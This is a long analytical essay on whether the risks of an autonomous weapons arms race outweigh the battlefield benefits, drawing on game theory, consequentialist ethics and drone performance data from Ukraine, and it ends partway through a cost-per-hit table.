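# Weighing an Autonomous Weapons Arms Race Against the Military Benefits

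## The question and the argument to be tested

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Supporters expect such weapons to keep soldiers out of danger and to hit the wrong people less often than soldiers do. Opponents expect an arms race that makes wars easier to start and harder to stop. Both sides may be right, in which case the dispute is over how many lives the weapons save in battle and how much danger they add outside it. Meanwhile, governments are going ahead with them. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and strengthen the military's drone operations, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

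### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means attacking it, and the directive's glossary defines selecting one as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. This definition dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current version drops the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

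The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can be switched between operating as an autonomous weapon and operating under human control. It is a fixed robotic gun for watching the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, and *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) describes its two modes. In unsupervised mode, the gun finds intruders, tracks them and fires without waiting for a human command, which makes it an autonomous weapon. In supervised mode, it finds and tracks them in the same way but fires only when a human operator gives the command. It is then in effect a remotely operated weapon, whose targets a human chooses from a distance, as the crews of most armed drones did before the 2020s.

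The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input, even if an operator can override it. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, lets its operators cancel an interception, but they have only a split second to do so. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore treat it as autonomous in practice.

The Pentagon classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if it attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has picked. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a borderline case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones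 arrive. The Pentagon's directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then search the area for them one by one. When Tan wrote, in July 2026, the Pentagon was reviewing the directive under a 90-day deadline.

The definition is also very broad. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes "select and engage" as the predominant view and points out that it covers mundane systems that have existed for decades. In 2011 the British defence ministry used a much narrower definition, which required a system to be capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". Hardly any existing weapon could do that. Amoroso and Tamburrini choose the American wording as a precaution, because the British one would postpone the whole discussion until the technology reached some undetermined point. They acknowledge that their choice puts Iron Dome in the same class as a future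 machine that hunts soldiers through a crowded city, so a judgment about the class may not apply to every weapon in it.

### How the arms race entered the debate

A few scholars had worried about an arms race earlier, but the concern became widely known on 28 July 2015, when AI and robotics researchers released an open letter at one of their field's main conferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed, has since gathered more than 34,000 signatures. The signatories granted that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties, but observed that this lowers the threshold for going to battle. They treated the key question as whether to start a global AI arms race, rather than weighing these two effects against each other. They thought such a race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power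 pushed ahead with AI weapons.

The signatories argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or expensive raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and sooner or later they would reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The ban would not cover cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because humans choose their targets.

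A month later, one of the letter's drafters explained how an arms race could start and why it would be dangerous, in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*. The drafter argued that states fear falling behind, and quoted Bob Work, then US Deputy Defense Secretary, who warned that an eroding technical lead would undermine America's ability to deter a conventional attack. If the United States responds by building machines that fight with less and less human direction, its rivals will want them too, and both sides will fear falling behind. The drafter argued that arms races raise both the chance that rivals clash and the chance that a clash escalates, but gave no figure for either.

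### Duties, consequences and how far to look

Objections to autonomous weapons come in two kinds. Deontological objections are based on duties and rights, such as the duty not to kill an innocent person even if the killing would do some greater good. Consequentialist objections are based on the view that an act or a rule is right or wrong according to the good and harm it brings about, and that nothing is ruled out in principle. In a lecture, *Ethical and legal reasons for banning Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Tamburrini (2017) called the two kinds "obligation-oriented" and "consequence-oriented".

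Deontological and consequentialist arguments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Deontological objections to autonomous weapons concern machines killing people, either because nobody weighed the particular death or because nobody will answer for it. These objections don't apply when no one is in the line of fire. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of an uncrewed underwater vehicle that trails another country's missile submarines. The vehicle hurts no one, but the submarines deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find and would survive to retaliate, so giving away their position weakens that deterrent. Only a consequentialist has grounds to object. Conversely, a machine that kills soldiers accurately and unsettles no rival might pass a consequentialist test and still violate a duty. In such a conflict, Amoroso and Tamburrini rank duties above consequences.

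Consequentialists also disagree among themselves, mostly about which effects to count. The relevant distinction, between narrow and wide appraisals, comes from Tamburrini (2016), *On banning autonomous weapons systems*. A narrow appraisal counts only the weapons' battlefield effects: who dies, how accurate the targeting is, and how many war crimes occur. A wide appraisal also counts the effects on arms racing, the outbreak of wars, deterrence and global stability.

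According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, people who defend autonomous weapons by their consequences have usually taken the narrow view. That view depends on an often unstated assumption that nothing much changes outside the battlefield. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the APA, offers moral reasons to continue development but explicitly sets aside arms races, economic cost and relative military might, and disclaims any all-things-considered verdict. A narrow appraisal is reasonable when its limits are stated this way, but it is a mistake to treat it as a complete assessment. The same applies to an opponent's list of dangers that leaves out the lives saved, since a wide appraisal has to include the battlefield too.

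### The wide consequentialist case for a ban

Guglielmo Tamburrini is a philosopher at the University of Naples Federico II; Daniele Amoroso is an international lawyer. Their argument from consequences runs as follows, with one premise (the fourth) made explicit:

1. If states permit autonomous weapons, some battles will probably kill fewer soldiers and bystanders.
2. Permission will also significantly raise the danger of a new arms race, lower the barriers to starting a war and weaken nuclear deterrence.
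3. The expected harm from the arms race, the easier wars and the weaker deterrence outweighs the expected benefit in battle.
4. States should adopt whichever collective rule has the better expected consequences.
5. States should therefore prohibit the production and deployment of autonomous weapons.

The question is whether a rule for all states should permit or prohibit autonomous weapons, not whether a particular weapon or attack is justified. Rule consequentialism is the philosophical term for judging such rules by their consequences. Neither a battle in which a machine spared a family nor one dreadful malfunction would settle the argument.

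The concession about casualties is drawn from the case made by defenders of autonomous weapons. They expect machines to aim better than soldiers and to hold fire more readily when a situation is unclear, because machines have no life of their own to protect. Amoroso and Tamburrini put little effort into disputing this, but say it covers only a small part of the issue.

Amoroso and Tamburrini describe several ways autonomous weapons could be dangerous. They argue that the weapons lower the barrier to war, because voters and parliaments in democracies recoil from military deaths, and a government that sends machines has fewer deaths to justify. They cite 2013, when the American and British governments dropped their plans to attack Syria in the face of public and parliamentary disapproval. The example is slightly awkward, because people objected even though the planned air and missile strikes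 put few American or British soldiers at risk. Their argument about nuclear weapons is more speculative. Large swarms flying at supersonic or hypersonic speed might destroy so much of an enemy's nuclear arsenal that it could no longer retaliate, which would make striking first attractive. They also list the spread of the weapons to oppressive regimes and terrorists, a faster pace of battle, unpredictable encounters between opposing machines, and hacking that sets off a war nobody intended.

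Unlike a more familiar legal objection, an argument of this kind does not weaken as the technology improves. Tamburrini's 2016 chapter also holds that present and foreseeable robots cannot meet the legal demands of telling civilians from fighters and keeping civilian harm in proportion. That objection supports a moratorium, a suspension until the machines are good enough. Machines that met these demands would answer the legal objection but would not slow an arms race, and might well speed one up.

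The argument then depends on the claim that the harms outweigh the benefits. Amoroso and Tamburrini say prohibition is the better rule because the "negative consequences outweigh the sum of the expected benefits", but they give no figures, not even rough ranges, for the probability of the arms race, the probability of a nuclear war or the number of deaths avoided. A few paragraphs later they say the harms "largely outweigh" the benefits, without having measured either in between. They also suggest, as a matter of international law, that each danger on its own is arguably enough to outlaw a permissive policy. A consequentialist could accept that only if each danger by itself outweighed all the benefits together.

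In 2017 armed forces used only fairly simple autonomous weapons, so both camps had to argue from expected consequences rather than observed ones. The two authors also acknowledge that export controls or a similar regime might keep the weapons from terrorists, and that Iron Dome and border sentries are not obviously destabilising. They concede that restrictions short of a ban might offset much of the danger, and that the argument from consequences alone therefore gives only limited support to a comprehensive ban.

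Critics have focused on the same weakness. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) holds that anyone who asks governments to give up a potentially transformative technology must meet a substantial burden of proof, and that security concerns show a need for regulation but don't meet that burden. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (the Latin refers to the rules on when a state may go to war) argues that people who object that these weapons make war more likely overlook how hard it is to calculate whether going to war is proportionate. This criticism is fair, but if nobody can make that calculation, supporters of the weapons can't claim that the benefits outweigh the harms either.

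### What "outweigh" has to mean

To say that an uncertain harm outweighs a likely benefit is to make a claim about expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that permitting a weapon is certain to save 1,000 lives in battle and adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a war that kills two million people:

- Expected benefit: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 lives saved
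- Expected cost: 0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000 lives lost

Permission then results in a net expected loss of 1,000 lives, even though the great war will almost certainly never happen. If the added chance is instead one in 4,000, the expected deaths from that war drop to 500 and permission saves 500 lives on balance. In both versions the weapon saves lives in battle and makes a catastrophic war more likely, so someone could accept the first two premises of the argument for a ban and still reject its conclusion, depending on how large they think the added chance is.

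Testing the claim therefore means finding the quantities behind it. The first step is to define the options, the world to compare them with, and the people whose interests count, because "costs" and "benefits" can't be measured until those are settled. Next come the military and humanitarian benefits, the costs of the race itself, and the effect on how wars break out and escalate. The loss of human control needs separate treatment, since it may not belong on the same scale as lives and money. After that come a numerical calculation and a method for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities. The report then applies the method to three kinds of weapon and, before concluding, turns the verdict into a rule that states could adopt.

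## Choosing the options, the baseline and whose interests count

A government deciding whether to build autonomous weapons and a conference deciding whether every state should give them up can agree on all the facts and still correctly reach opposite answers. The government has to treat its rivals' plans as largely fixed, while the conference is trying to change them. The answer also depends on what the weapons would replace, whose deaths count and how many years the assessment covers.

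### One state's choice or a rule for all

Amoroso and Tamburrini ask about a rule for all states, while several of their critics ask what a single state should do. A game with two states shows how different these questions are. Each payoff is an invented number that combines everything a state's leaders care about, from soldiers' lives to the risk of war. Zero represents a world in which neither state has the weapons.

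| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: +2 |
| **A builds** | A: +2, B: −4 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If A's leaders expect B to refrain, building gets them +2 and refraining gets them 0. If they expect B to build, building gets them −2 and refraining gets them −4. They do better by building in either case, and so do B's leaders, who face the same numbers. Both states therefore build and end up at −2, though both could have had 0 by refraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The +2 came from having a weapon the rival lacked, so that advantage disappears when both build, while the downsides of the race remain.

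In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, the philosopher and former Royal Marine Tom Simpson answered the 2015 open letter from the position of a single state. Simpson thinks it "unquestionable" that the world would be better if these weapons never existed, but denies that this obliges any state to go without them. Simpson argues that the world would also be better without war, but a nation may still prepare for one until someone finds a way to enforce a universal ban on war. Simpson asks whether the people arming the American infantry in the late 1940s should have declined to develop the M16 if simple and highly effective rifles were on the way. Simpson also expects small autonomous weapons to reach the wrong hands within 20 years, and thinks only swarms of such weapons can stop other swarms, so the letter's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons fails.

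In the game, Simpson compares a state's two choices when its rival builds, where building gives −2 and not building gives −4. Building is then sound advice to a government, and it is compatible with trying to get both states to 0. Simpson wants "serious efforts" at arms control and would accept a ban that rivals and enemies also kept. Simpson finds such a ban plausible for advanced weapons, which few actors can make and whose test programmes are visible, but not for anything a person could build in a basement.

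Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped publish the letter, argued the other side in The Conversation. He was replying to Jai Galliott, a philosopher who had recommended welcoming the weapons, rather than to Simpson. Walsh complained that Galliott neither addressed the letter's warning about an arms race nor said where such a race would lead. He argued that anyone who opposes an arms-control proposal has to say what endpoint they propose instead.

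It's a reasonable demand, and a wide appraisal can't avoid it. A supporter of the weapons who has shown only that −2 beats −4 hasn't explained why the world should settle for −2. But supporters of a ban owe an endpoint too. If only one side keeps the ban, that side ends up at −4, so they can't simply compare the race with a world in which everyone complies. (Cheating is a matter for the design of the treaty.)

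### When restraint pays if the other side shows it

The conflict between the two answers depends on the +2 that a state gets for building alone. Suppose it gets −1 instead, because its lead would be short and a frightened rival is dangerous, and the other payoffs stay the same. A now prefers to refrain if B refrains, since 0 is better than −1, but still prefers to build if B builds. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each is tempted to settle for a hare because the other might wander off.

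Both refraining is now a stable outcome, and so is both building. Which one the states reach depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability, in the eyes of A's leaders, that B will refrain. Their expected values are:

- Refrain: *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × (−4) = −4 + 4*p*
- Build: *p* × (−1) + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = −2 + *p*

The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds. Above that point A should refrain, and below it A should build, even though A's leaders would prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. A diplomat who raises their confidence that B will refrain from 60% to 70% therefore changes the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising that confidence makes no difference, because A builds even when certain that B won't. A treaty then has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing a side that builds alone.

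A model of a race towards superintelligence, rather than autonomous weapons, shows how a race can turn from the first kind of game into the second. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. The catastrophe ruins both states, whoever causes it. Both race when this loss is small compared with the prize for winning. If the loss is large enough, each prefers to pause as long as the other does, but must trust the other to do so. The states are most tempted to race when they are almost level, and less tempted as the winner's advantage shrinks.

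Autonomous weapons fit that model only partly, because a swarm that wins a battle mainly hurts the loser. But an accidental war or weaker nuclear deterrence would also harm the builder. The race is probably a stag hunt if those dangers are large relative to the battlefield advantage, and probably a prisoner's dilemma if they are small. Estimates of escalation risk therefore affect which game applies as well as how much harm to expect.

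Telling the two games apart requires evidence of what each side would do if it were sure that the other was holding back. Plous looked for such evidence in the nuclear race. For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), Plous surveyed the US Senate and a group standing in for Soviet political elites, and reviewed both governments' declarations. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993) added surveys in which Australian and Israeli legislators estimated what Soviet and American leaders wanted. Plous concluded that preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but that a "perceptual dilemma" had become the better description. In a perceptual dilemma, both sides have the preferences of a stag hunt, liking mutual reductions best and fearing disarming alone most, but each believes that the other has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and would most like to arm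 alone.

Surveys and speeches are weak evidence of what a state wants, because a leader who wants to arm alone has every reason to claim to prefer mutual restraint. Foreign legislators can report how they see a superpower, which is useful for studying misperception but doesn't reveal what the superpower wants. Plous's proposed remedy, a clear and time-limited series of disarmament initiatives, would also be a better test. If a state halted a programme for a fixed period, it could see whether its rival did the same, which no declaration could show.

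For autonomous weapons, the evidence so far fits either game. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior American defence officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do. A state in a stag hunt would say that, but so would a state that wanted an excuse to build them anyway. On 21 November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept a UN conference of 128 states from opening negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them. The refusal looks like evidence against a stag hunt, but a government that wanted mutual restraint might also have refused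 if it doubted that its rivals would keep their word.

Analysts often choose which game to use. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match AI risks with six standard games. Of 1,612 risks, 604 involved several actors whose choices affected one another, and these fitted about three games each on average. In the paper's example of a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous weapons. The model wrote that scenario to have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so it is not evidence that real ministers face one.

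### What the weapons would replace

A weapon saves lives only in comparison with whatever would otherwise have done the job. Suppose an army could carry out the same campaign in three ways, with these invented death tolls:

| Force | Own soldiers killed | Civilians killed | Expected deaths from extra wars and escalation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Infantry | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Remotely operated drones | 0 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
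| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |

The autonomous weapons save one life compared with infantry, but result in three more deaths than remotely operated drones. Whether they appear to save lives therefore depends on the baseline, even though the facts about the weapons are the same in both comparisons.

Someone using such a table can easily cheat, perhaps without noticing, by measuring benefits against one baseline and costs against another. A supporter can compare battle deaths with the infantry's, which gives 13 lives saved, and the wider dangers with those of the drones, which gives only four lives lost, and report a net gain of nine. An opponent who swaps the two baselines gets one life saved and 12 lost, a net loss of 11. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but an appraisal has to use the same baseline for benefits and costs or, better still, rank all the options together.

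Kyle Bogosian, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who had served in a field artillery unit, argued that banning autonomous weapons but keeping remotely operated ones would leave states about as willing to fight. Leaders may fight more readily when their own soldiers stay at home, and people who operate military vehicles remotely also stay at home. Because this risk comes from the soldiers' absence, it should not be counted against autonomy.

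Comparing autonomous weapons with remotely controlled ones seriously weakens the case for a ban. When Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that robots reduce a parliament's control over decisions about war, they refer readers to earlier work on the drones that the United States used over Libya in 2011, which human operators flew. The comparison weakens the case for autonomous weapons just as much, because if remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger, defenders of these weapons can't credit autonomy with saving them.

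Remote control needs a radio link, however, and the Congressional Research Service reports that autonomous weapons are expected to operate where an enemy has jammed or cut communications. In such places the realistic alternatives may be infantry, an autonomous weapon or no attack. Autonomy does keep soldiers out of danger there, and any extra readiness to fight counts against it. Whether Bogosian's objection holds therefore depends on how much of a future war would be fought without a reliable link.

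Bogosian also pointed out that the argument from absent soldiers would condemn body armour and medics, which nobody wants to ban. A consequentialist can accept the comparison but reply that the effects differ in size, since armour somewhat reduces deaths on the side that wears it, while a fully automated force might suffer none.

In a longer essay, *On AI Weapons* (2019), Bogosian applied the same discipline to the people involved. Critics worry that a commander who sends machines is further from the killing than an infantryman who pulls a trigger. Bogosian called this a false comparison, since the machine that replaces the infantryman has no psychology and the commander was already at a distance. The right comparison is between a commander with infantry and a commander with machines. That seems correct but incomplete, because replacing infantry with machines also removes people who might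 have refused to fire.

A third possible baseline is the world as it is, which already contains autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini list the German MANTIS air-defence system, Israel's Harpy and Harop (which loiter in the air before attacking) and a Turkish gun tower for the Syrian border. Their clearest example is Brimstone, a British air-launched missile with two modes. In one, a human operator picks out the vehicle to destroy, while in the other the operator loads data marking out an area, and the missile searches it for enemy armour and attacks without further input. Judged against today's world, a ban would take away a mode that air forces already have, and perhaps a missile shield over a city, so its disadvantages are larger and easier to see than if it were judged against a world with no autonomous weapons, where it would only forgo something new.

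Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, saw a reason to settle the matter early, since people find it easier to forgo a future gain than to sacrifice one they have come to count on. This psychological difference can decide what governments agree to, even if the number of lives at stake is the same. Walsh denied that a weapon's existence is an obstacle to banning it. Armies had anti-personnel mines before the Ottawa Treaty banned them in 1997, and states have since destroyed 46 million. China and the United States had developed blinding lasers before a ban on them took effect in 1998.

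Arguments about the burden of proof also depend on a baseline, usually an unstated one. An argument in Ethik und Militär places the burden on opponents of the weapons. It starts from a state's right to ensure security by military means, so having the weapons is the default and giving them up needs justifying. Someone who started from the right of people elsewhere not to be put at risk would place the burden on supporters. Neither starting point helps to estimate how many people will die.

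### Whose lives count

The table above has no column for enemy soldiers, an omission a general staff might accept. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe consequentialist defenders of autonomous weapons who do include enemy soldiers, since they expect fewer casualties on both sides and among bystanders. Including them can matter a great deal, because a weapon that protects the army using it but kills opposing conscripts more efficiently is a success if enemy deaths are ignored and possibly a disaster if they are counted.

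The Iraq War shows how much the result depends on whose lives count. Bogosian puts the deaths at 4,800 among the coalition, 35,000 among Iraqi combatants and 100,000 among civilians. Suppose the coalition had sent only machines, which killed exactly as many Iraqis. If only coalition lives count, automation saves 4,800 people per war, and additional automated wars can't offset that gain because they kill no one in the coalition. If all lives count equally, each automated war still kills 135,000 people, and a rise of about 3.6% in the number of such wars cancels the gain. Bogosian argues that campaigns to stabilise a country do good at least half the time, and so would not accept that every additional war is a loss. But that argument is also about the people who live there, so an appraisal that leaves them out can't use it.

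Concern for foreigners can also remove the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A's leaders care about B's people, and add each point of B's payoff to their own original payoff with a weight *w*, where 0 is indifference and 1 is equal concern. If B refrains, building is now worth 2 − 4*w* to A's leaders and refraining is worth 0. If B builds, building is worth −2 − 2*w* and refraining is worth −4 + 2*w*. In both cases refraining is better once *w* exceeds one-half. On these numbers, Simpson's claim that no state is obliged to go without the weapons requires a government to value its own people more than twice as highly as its rival's. Most governments probably do, and many philosophers think this is permissible. A strict consequentialist who counts everyone equally would have to tell A to refrain even if B builds, unless B would use its lead to do harm that the payoffs don't include.

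People in third countries don't decide whether the weapons get built, but they can suffer if the weapons spread to their own rulers or to terrorists, or if a war crosses their borders. Counting their losses makes the outcome where both countries build worse than the table shows. It also makes one country's gain from building alone harder to defend as a benefit to the world.

Adding up deaths may not be enough, even when everybody is counted. Cobben and colleagues compared three ways of ranking outcomes, including by the total of the payoffs and by the payoff of whoever does worst. The three agreed in 90% of their scenarios. They also agree in the two-state game, where mutual restraint has both the highest total and the best result for the worse-off state. On the battlefield, they can differ. A weapon that saves ten soldiers but kills five more villagers reduces total deaths by five, but the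 villagers bear a risk that brings them no benefit. For Simpson and Müller, the crucial moral question is whether such transfers of risk are fair. They conclude that some autonomous weapons will pass this test, so it does not amount to a ban, but a weapon can fail it even if it saves lives overall.

### Over what period

Suppose the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma are yearly amounts, and A builds now while B needs three years to catch up. A gains 2 a year for three years, then loses 2 a year. An appraisal that stops after three years shows a gain of 6, but that gain is gone by the end of the sixth year, and after ten years A has lost 8 overall. Someone who judges the weapons by their first war is likely to count only the years before B catches up.

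Whether the loss is a reason to refrain depends on what B would have done if A had not built. If B built only because A did, A would have stayed at 0 by holding back, and building was a mistake. If B was going to have the weapons in the fourth year anyway, A would be at −28 after ten years if it never built them and at −14 if it waited and built alongside B, so building early, at −8, was the least bad option. Simpson's M16 example assumes that the rival will get the weapon regardless. The open letter describes a race that a major power sets off by pushing ahead, which assumes, at least in part, that the rival would not otherwise build.

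Amoroso and Tamburrini say their verdict comes from "sufficiently enlarging the temporal and spatial horizon" of the consequences. Enlarging it further would not necessarily support that verdict. Bogosian expects machines to become more reliable than soldiers in the long run, and fears that adopting norms against the weapons now would make it harder to deploy better ones later. The case for continued development on the Blog of the APA is more cautious about the long term, and says there should be no ban, "at least not now". Later generations therefore count on both sides, since better machines might spare them but they would also inherit the arms race. The benefit Bogosian expects requires that the machines improve and that armies want them to spare civilians, while the race could begin with the cruder weapons that states can build today.

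## Estimating the military and humanitarian benefits

Supporters credit autonomous weapons with seven main benefits. The weapons keep soldiers out of enemy fire, pick and hit targets more accurately than people do, and feel neither fear nor a wish for revenge. They keep working when an enemy jams their radio link, react to an incoming missile faster than a human operator can, and cost less than the troops they replace. They also help a small army hold off a large one. The war in Ukraine has produced figures for some of these claims, but others are still supported only by argument. Several of the benefits last only until the enemy has the same weapons, so appraising them also requires estimating how much of each would remain after that.

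### Killing fewer of the wrong people

The best-known humanitarian argument, from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, starts from the reasons soldiers kill unnecessarily. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) lists these as rage, revenge and errors from fatigue. A machine doesn't tire and presumably has no emotions. It also has no life to lose. A soldier who sees an armed man in a doorway may shoot at once, because waiting to find out whether he is a fighter or a farmer guarding his house could be fatal. A robot can wait to see whether the man fires, because the army would lose only equipment if he did. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (Müller, 2016) quotes Joseph Dyer, a former admiral and then an executive at the robot maker iRobot, as saying that robots "can fire second".

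An army still has to choose to make its robots hold fire until they are attacked. Robots cost money, and a commander who is short of them may prefer to have them fire first. A remotely operated drone can also hold fire, because its pilot is miles away, so compared with such drones, autonomy removes only the pilot's anger and fatigue. A machine that follows its programming perfectly may still kill the wrong people. Horowitz gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which targets radars and would destroy one on top of a school just as it would one on a military base.

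Müller adds that robots don't rape, and that the data they record would make war crimes easier to prove. Müller expects the machines to make some errors because their judgement and common sense are limited, but concludes that they would make war somewhat less terrible. Because war causes so much suffering, Müller considers even a modest reduction extremely valuable. The argument includes no estimate of how large the reduction would be.

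Simpson and Müller decide how many errors to accept from an autonomous weapon as they would for any other piece of engineering. Engineers build a bridge to carry a stated load and withstand a stated flood, because protecting it against every flood would use money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". For autonomous weapons, they require that civilians' risk of unjust death be lower than it would be with an all-human army, and as low as the technology allows.

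Simpson and Müller object to unfair transfers of risk. They illustrate this with a case in which 20 million people each face a 1-in-500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as high for the remaining million, which leaves 11. Simpson and Müller find the second policy objectionable even though it saves more lives, because it protects most people by endangering the rest. They therefore require that the risk fall for the civilians in the war zone themselves.

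Checking whether a weapon meets a limit on civilian deaths takes a lot of data. A single death doesn't show that the weapon is too dangerous. Suppose the limit is that no more than one attack in 100 may kill a civilian. A weapon exactly at that limit would still have about a 5% chance of killing no civilians in 300 attacks. An army would therefore need roughly 300 attacks without a civilian death, in realistic conditions, to be 95% confident that its weapon did better than the limit.

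In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who supports prohibition, concedes that critics have underrated the argument for letting machines choose targets, at least in a few "specific restricted domains". Simpson and Müller suggest that these might be air-to-air combat and fighting underwater, in space or on nearly uninhabited land. Civilians rarely go to such places or are easy to identify there. That makes the weapons easier to justify, but it also leaves few civilians for them to save, so their benefit there is mostly military.

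### Sparing soldiers

Remote control already keeps soldiers away from the front, and Müller accepts that autonomy reduces an army's own casualties only slightly further. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones, and no infantry. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes this as the first fully unmanned operation. But people steered the machines from a distance, so any soldiers' lives saved were a benefit of remote control rather than autonomy.

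Erich Riesen, the philosopher who argued for continued development on the Blog of the APA, looks for a benefit of autonomous weapons that remote control doesn't provide. The philosopher Bradley Strawser had defended drones on the principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this principle to psychological and moral risk, meaning trauma, depression and the guilt of having killed wrongly. Drone pilots are physically safe but still decide whom to kill, and Horowitz cites research showing that they suffer post-traumatic stress disorder at rates similar to those of pilots in the cockpit. Autonomy might reduce that harm.

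Some guilt would remain, because designers, testers and commanders would share the blame for a machine's mistakes. Riesen thinks sharing it is an improvement in itself, because the harm from guilt, like the harm from pain, grows faster than the amount. If the harm were the square of each person's share, one person with ten units of guilt would suffer a harm of 100, while ten people with one unit each would suffer a combined harm of 10. The square is only an illustration, and Riesen calls the idea that shared responsibility protects people from trauma a hunch.

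Riesen also argues that machines could spare enemy soldiers' lives. Soldiers can rarely use non-lethal weapons without great danger to themselves, whereas an army can risk losing a machine. John Canning has proposed a machine that targets weapons instead of the people carrying them. Riesen concedes that remotely operated machines could also fight this way, so the benefit comes from the soldier's absence rather than from autonomy. The argument for deployment applies only to machines that comply with the laws of war at least as well as weapons under human control.

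### Hit rates and costs in Ukraine

Most of the battlefield evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles and usually crashes into the target. Jamming can cut the radio link, and hills or buildings may block it as the drone descends. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this problem. The pilot finds the target, confirms it and locks on, and an onboard computer then uses the camera to steer the drone the rest of the way. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a drone that was launched about 20 kilometres away from a vehicle, kept its lock on it and dived despite a poor link.

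Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because a human picks the target. Its record shows what a weapon gains by steering itself, but is much weaker evidence that a weapon can choose targets well.

According to CSIS, this kind of guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold increase, although the midpoints of the two ranges imply a fivefold increase. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian military officials and drone companies, several of whom agreed on them. Their agreement is some evidence for the figures, but companies that sell guidance systems have an interest in a high figure. Interviews also can't show whether pilots used drones with and without the guidance against equally difficult targets.

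Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months as a volunteer in eastern Ukraine, on a team flying drones without terminal guidance. By Jajcay's count, 43% of the team's sorties hit the intended target and detonated properly. Including missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference lowers the rate to between 20% and 30%. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of sorties.

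Jajcay's numbers allow a rough check on the claims for guidance. If enemy jammers brought down 31 sorties in every 100, then 43 of the other 69, or 62%, succeeded. If guidance had rescued every jammed drone, and those drones had succeeded as often as the rest, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to 62%, a relative gain of a little under half. Guidance can also correct bad steering, so the real gain might be larger. But even with a 75% success rate, the middle of the range CSIS gives, this team would have improved by about three-quarters, far less than fivefold.

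The difference is mainly in the starting point. CSIS itself reports that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50% without guidance, so guidance helps ordinary pilots most. It also shortens their training. Jajcay says the standard course for drone pilots takes about five weeks and leaves them needing more practice, while CSIS says soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less.

The same figures give a rough cost per hit. Jajcay puts the materials for one sortie at about $500, and a Ukrainian company told CSIS that its guidance module costs $50 to $100. The table uses $100 for the module and the midpoints of the CSIS ranges.

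| Drone | Cost per sortie | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without guidance, typical pilot (CSIS) | $500 | 15% | $3,333 |
| Without guidance, Jajcay's team | $500 | 43% | $1,163 |
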